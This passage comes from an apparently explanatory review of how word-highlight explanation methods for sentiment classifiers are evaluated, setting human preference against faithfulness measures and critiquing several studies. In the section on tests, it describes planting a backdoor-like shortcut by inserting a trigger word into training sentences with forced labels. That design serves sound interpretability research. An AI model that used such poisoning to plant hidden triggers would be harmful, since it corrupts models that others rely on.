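| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | Log-odds | −1.056 | −0.789 | −0.809 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | Comprehensiveness | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.235 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | Sufficiency | 0.416 | 0.418 | 0.388 |

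If the logarithms are natural, DIG's log-odds score of −1.259 means that replacing the 20% of words it ranked highest with padding typically cut the predicted label's probability to 28% of its original value, compared with 39% for integrated gradients and 46% for GradientSHAP. DIG led substantially on this measure, and annotators also ranked it first on both datasets.

The automatic results are less consistent than Sanyal and Ren suggest. They write that DIG outperformed the other methods on all the measures in eight of nine combinations of classifier and dataset, but in their reported results, one variant of DIG beat every other method on all three measures in only four. In all three combinations with BERT, another method had better sufficiency than either variant of DIG. On Rotten Tomatoes with RoBERTa, integrated gradients had slightly higher comprehensiveness (0.149 against 0.148).

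Even a perfect match between the human and automatic rankings would be weak evidence that people can recognise faithful highlights, because a random ranking of three methods would match one time in six. A single feature of DIG's highlights, such as sparseness, could also have raised its place in both rankings, in which case the match would not be evidence of that ability.

A bigger problem is that these are averages over different sets of sentences: 50 per dataset for the annotators and about 2,000 for the automatic scores. Imagine a study with 100 sentences in which DIG is more comprehensive than integrated gradients on 70, and annotators prefer DIG on 60. Those totals are compatible with very different relations between preference and comprehensiveness:

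| Possible relation | DIG preferred, of the 70 sentences where it is more comprehensive | DIG preferred, of the 30 where it is less comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 55 (79%) | 5 (17%) |
| None | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Negative | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) |

DIG does better on both averages in every row, but the first row is the only one where an annotator's preference helps us tell which explanation of a particular sentence is more comprehensive. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a researcher would need the individual rankings and the automatic scores for the same sentences.

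### Studies that measured both properties

El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, compared LIME, SHAP and anchors on eight sentiment classifiers. Anchors looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when random words replace the others. To measure plausibility, the researchers compared each method's words with those that ten data scientists had marked in 1,973 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. To measure faithfulness, they gave each classifier only the words from an explanation and recorded its accuracy.

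Anchors agreed best with the marked words, but six of the eight classifiers were least accurate on the words it selected. BERT's accuracy was 67.3% on the words from anchors, 87.6% on those from SHAP and 92.6% on those from LIME. El Zini and colleagues conclude that anchors is the most plausible of the three methods and LIME the most faithful.

Their plausibility result is easier to accept than their faithfulness result. Accuracy measures how often the selected words lead to the true label, but a faithful explanation should lead to the classifier's own label, even when that label is wrong. With LIME's words, seven of the eight classifiers were more accurate than reported for full texts, and one simple network rose from 71.4% to 88.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that LIME picks words with concentrated sentiment. That is probably right, but picking such words isn't the same as showing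 why the classifier made its prediction. The full-text accuracies also seem to come from IMDB reviews rather than the sentences the methods explained, so we can't tell how many predictions changed. A better test would have been to count how often a classifier gives the selected words the same label as the full sentence.

The words that annotators marked are an uncertain standard too. In 934 of the 1,973 sentences, no word was marked by all of the sentence's annotators. These include 82 sentences whose sentiment depended on outside knowledge, such as "not even the hanson brothers can save it".

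*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found no consistent relation between plausibility and faithfulness across eight versions of BERT and RoBERTa that detect biased news sentences. To measure plausibility, the researchers compared attention-based attribution scores with words that experts had marked as biased. To test faithfulness, they masked the biased words and restored the original activity of the 30 most influential attention heads, which are parts of the network that pass information between words. They then measured how much of the difference between the predictions for biased and unbiased sentences came back.

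The RoBERTa models had some of the most plausible highlights but often did poorly on the attention-head test, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence about whether word highlights are faithful. A model that spreads its computation over many heads would do badly on the test even if its highlights were perfectly faithful. Restoring 30 heads also covers 21% of the 144 heads in the smaller models but 8% of the 384 in the larger ones. With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models.

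They also tried to make the highlights more plausible by training half of the models to focus their attention on the words the experts had marked. With the scoring method that generally matched the experts best, this helped only the large RoBERTa model, whose score rose from 0.620 to 0.661 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other three models' scores fell. Strout and colleagues had more success training a classifier on human rationales, though their highlights covered whole sentences.

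Sun argues that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task, partly because highlights on single words can't show how words work together. When a model checks a claim against evidence, it may matter that the same name appears in both, but highlighting the name in each doesn't show that the model compared them. The format can therefore make a highlight less faithful, however good the scores are.

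### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A deletion test is itself a kind of explanation method, because it measures a word's importance by removing the word. Ju and colleagues argue that such a test therefore favours explanation methods that work in a similar way. They compared three methods on SST-2 with a BERT classifier, using three ways of changing the sentences. Higher scores are better in every column:

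| Method | How it scores a word or phrase | Deleting the top words | Replacing the top words with likely alternatives | Padding the less important words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Deletes the word | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | Averages over likely replacements | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | Pads the rest of the sentence | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method came first on the test most like its own procedure, so a researcher could make any of the three win by choosing the test. When a highlight covers just one word, comprehensiveness and leave-one-out both measure how much the probability falls when that word is deleted. Leave-one-out picks the word with the largest fall, so no other method can score higher on comprehensiveness.

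The log-odds score may also have favored DIG and integrated gradients over GradientSHAP, because it replaces words with the padding token that both methods use as their baseline. Any such advantage doesn't always determine the ranking, since GradientSHAP had a slightly better log-odds score than integrated gradients on Rotten Tomatoes with BERT.

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to compare methods quantitatively. That seems too strong, since without such tests we would often have to judge explanations by how plausible they look. It's more reasonable to remove words in several ways and to be cautious when a method leads under only one of them.

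They also criticise a test in which researchers change a few words in a sentence and fault the explanation method if the attribution scores change a lot. The classifier may have relied on different words in the new sentence, even if its label stayed the same. If it relied on "film" in our example, replacing "film" with "movie" should change the highlights.

Even with a fixed rule for removing words, two measures can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with an artificial model that has four input features. We can think of these as four words. With all four, the probability of the predicted label is 1. Three explanations each highlight two words:

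| Highlighted words | Probability with only these words | Probability without these words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Words 2 and 3 are the best choice by sufficiency, and words 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness. Words 1 and 2 are the worst choice on both measures, but they come from the explanation that is best on a third measure, infidelity, which measures how well the attribution scores predict the change in output when the input changes. Removing each of the four words on its own lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The explanation gives exactly these scores, but they don't account for what happens when two words are removed together.

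Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. A highlight could mean that the prediction depends on these words, that these words are enough to support it, or that the scores predict the effect of changing each word. None of these is the only correct meaning of "faithful", so researchers have to justify their choice by how people will use the explanation.

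They illustrate this with the reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise a model's estimate of risk by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives 2 points each to the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But fixing either of the first two factors would lower the estimate by 4 points, more than fixing either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

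The "charming film" example can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose the model gives the label a probability of 0.92 when it sees only "charming" and 0.60 when it sees only "film". Sufficiency is then 0.03 for "charming" and 0.35 for "film", so "charming" is better by sufficiency and "film" by comprehensiveness. This can happen because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Annotators who chose "charming" would have preferred the highlight that is enough to support the label, so it would be unfair to call their choice simply unfaithful.

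Annotators in the DIG study chose the explanation that "best justifies the prediction", which sounds closer to sufficiency than to the other measures. On that measure, GradientSHAP beat DIG on Rotten Tomatoes, and DIG led integrated gradients by only 0.002. A developer looking for words that a classifier shouldn't depend on would care more about comprehensiveness. Researchers should decide what a highlight is meant to show before they calculate any scores.

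### Tests that connect preference and faithfulness

One way to avoid this uncertainty is to build a classifier whose reasons we know. A researcher can plant a shortcut by inserting a neutral word, such as "Tuesday", into 10% of the training sentences and labelling those sentences positive regardless of their sentiment. After training, the researcher inserts "Tuesday" into negative test sentences that the classifier gets right. If the prediction flips to positive, the inserted word caused the change. Inserting "Monday" into the same sentences shows whether any out-of-place word would have the same effect.

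In sentences whose prediction flips only when "Tuesday" is present, a faithful method should give "Tuesday" one of its highest scores. Random scores would put it first in about 5% of 20-word sentences. Annotators then rank the highlighted versions as usual. If method A puts "Tuesday" first in 90% of these sentences and method B does so in 30%, but annotators prefer B in 75%, then choosing by annotator preference would select the method that usually fails to rank the word behind the flip first.

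A second group of annotators could see the same versions along with the label the classifier gives when "Tuesday" is removed. If this group prefers method A, people can recognise a faithful highlight when they have evidence about the classifier, and the first group lacked that evidence. The researcher should use several shortcut words and mix in ordinary sentences, or annotators may guess how the test works.

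Planted shortcuts are easier to find than most of what a classifier learns. A method that finds a planted word such as "Tuesday" may still fail when the label depends on a combination of words. The researcher can make the test harder with a shortcut that works only when two words appear together. A method that passes this harder test can find that kind of cause, but it may do worse on a classifier trained on ordinary data.

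Another design uses an ordinary classifier and picks pairs of words from the same sentence. In some pairs, plausibility and faithfulness conflict, as with "charming" and "film". If annotators choose the plausible word in 85% of these pairs, plausibility matters more to them than faithfulness. To find such pairs, the researcher can use a language model to estimate how plausible each word looks, since Qu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between a language model's estimates and people's judgements of which sentiment 600 words convey.

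Other pairs should contain two equally plausible words with very different effects on the prediction. For example, "charming" and "touching" are both eight-letter words of praise, but removing one might lower the probability by 0.05 and removing the other by 0.50. If both are highlighted with the same colour intensity, annotators have almost no basis for choosing between them, because they can't see the classifier's behaviour. If they still chose the more influential word clearly more than half the time, their preferences would give some information about faithfulness beyond plausibility. The researcher should measure each word's effect by both deletion and replacement, and keep only pairs for which the two methods agree.

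Researchers who already have rankings can correlate the annotators' order of the methods with the order by comprehensiveness for each sentence, and then average the correlations over all sentences. With three methods and no ties, the correlation for a single sentence can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so it provides little evidence by itself. But if the two orders are unrelated, the average has an expected value of 0 and a standard error of about 0.71 divided by the square root of the number of sentences. That is 0.10 for 50 sentences and 0.05 for 200, so an average of 0.3 over 50 sentences would be good evidence of a relation.

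Comparing methods within each sentence matters most when annotators give ratings. For every method, a sentence with one strong adjective may get high ratings and high comprehensiveness, while a sarcastic sentence may score low on both. Pooling all the ratings would then produce a positive correlation even if annotators couldn't tell which method was more faithful on any given sentence.

For two methods, A and B, a regression can also separate a general liking for one method from a response to comprehensiveness:

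$$\log\frac{P(\text{A above B})}{P(\text{B above A})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{comp}_A - \text{comp}_B)$$

Here β₀ is the preference for A when both versions are equally comprehensive, and β₁ is how much that preference changes as A becomes more comprehensive than B. A large β₀ with a β₁ near zero would mean that people like A's highlights for some reason other than comprehensiveness, such as their look. The researcher should repeat the analysis with sufficiency, and separately for right and wrong predictions, since a relation found on right predictions may not hold for wrong ones.
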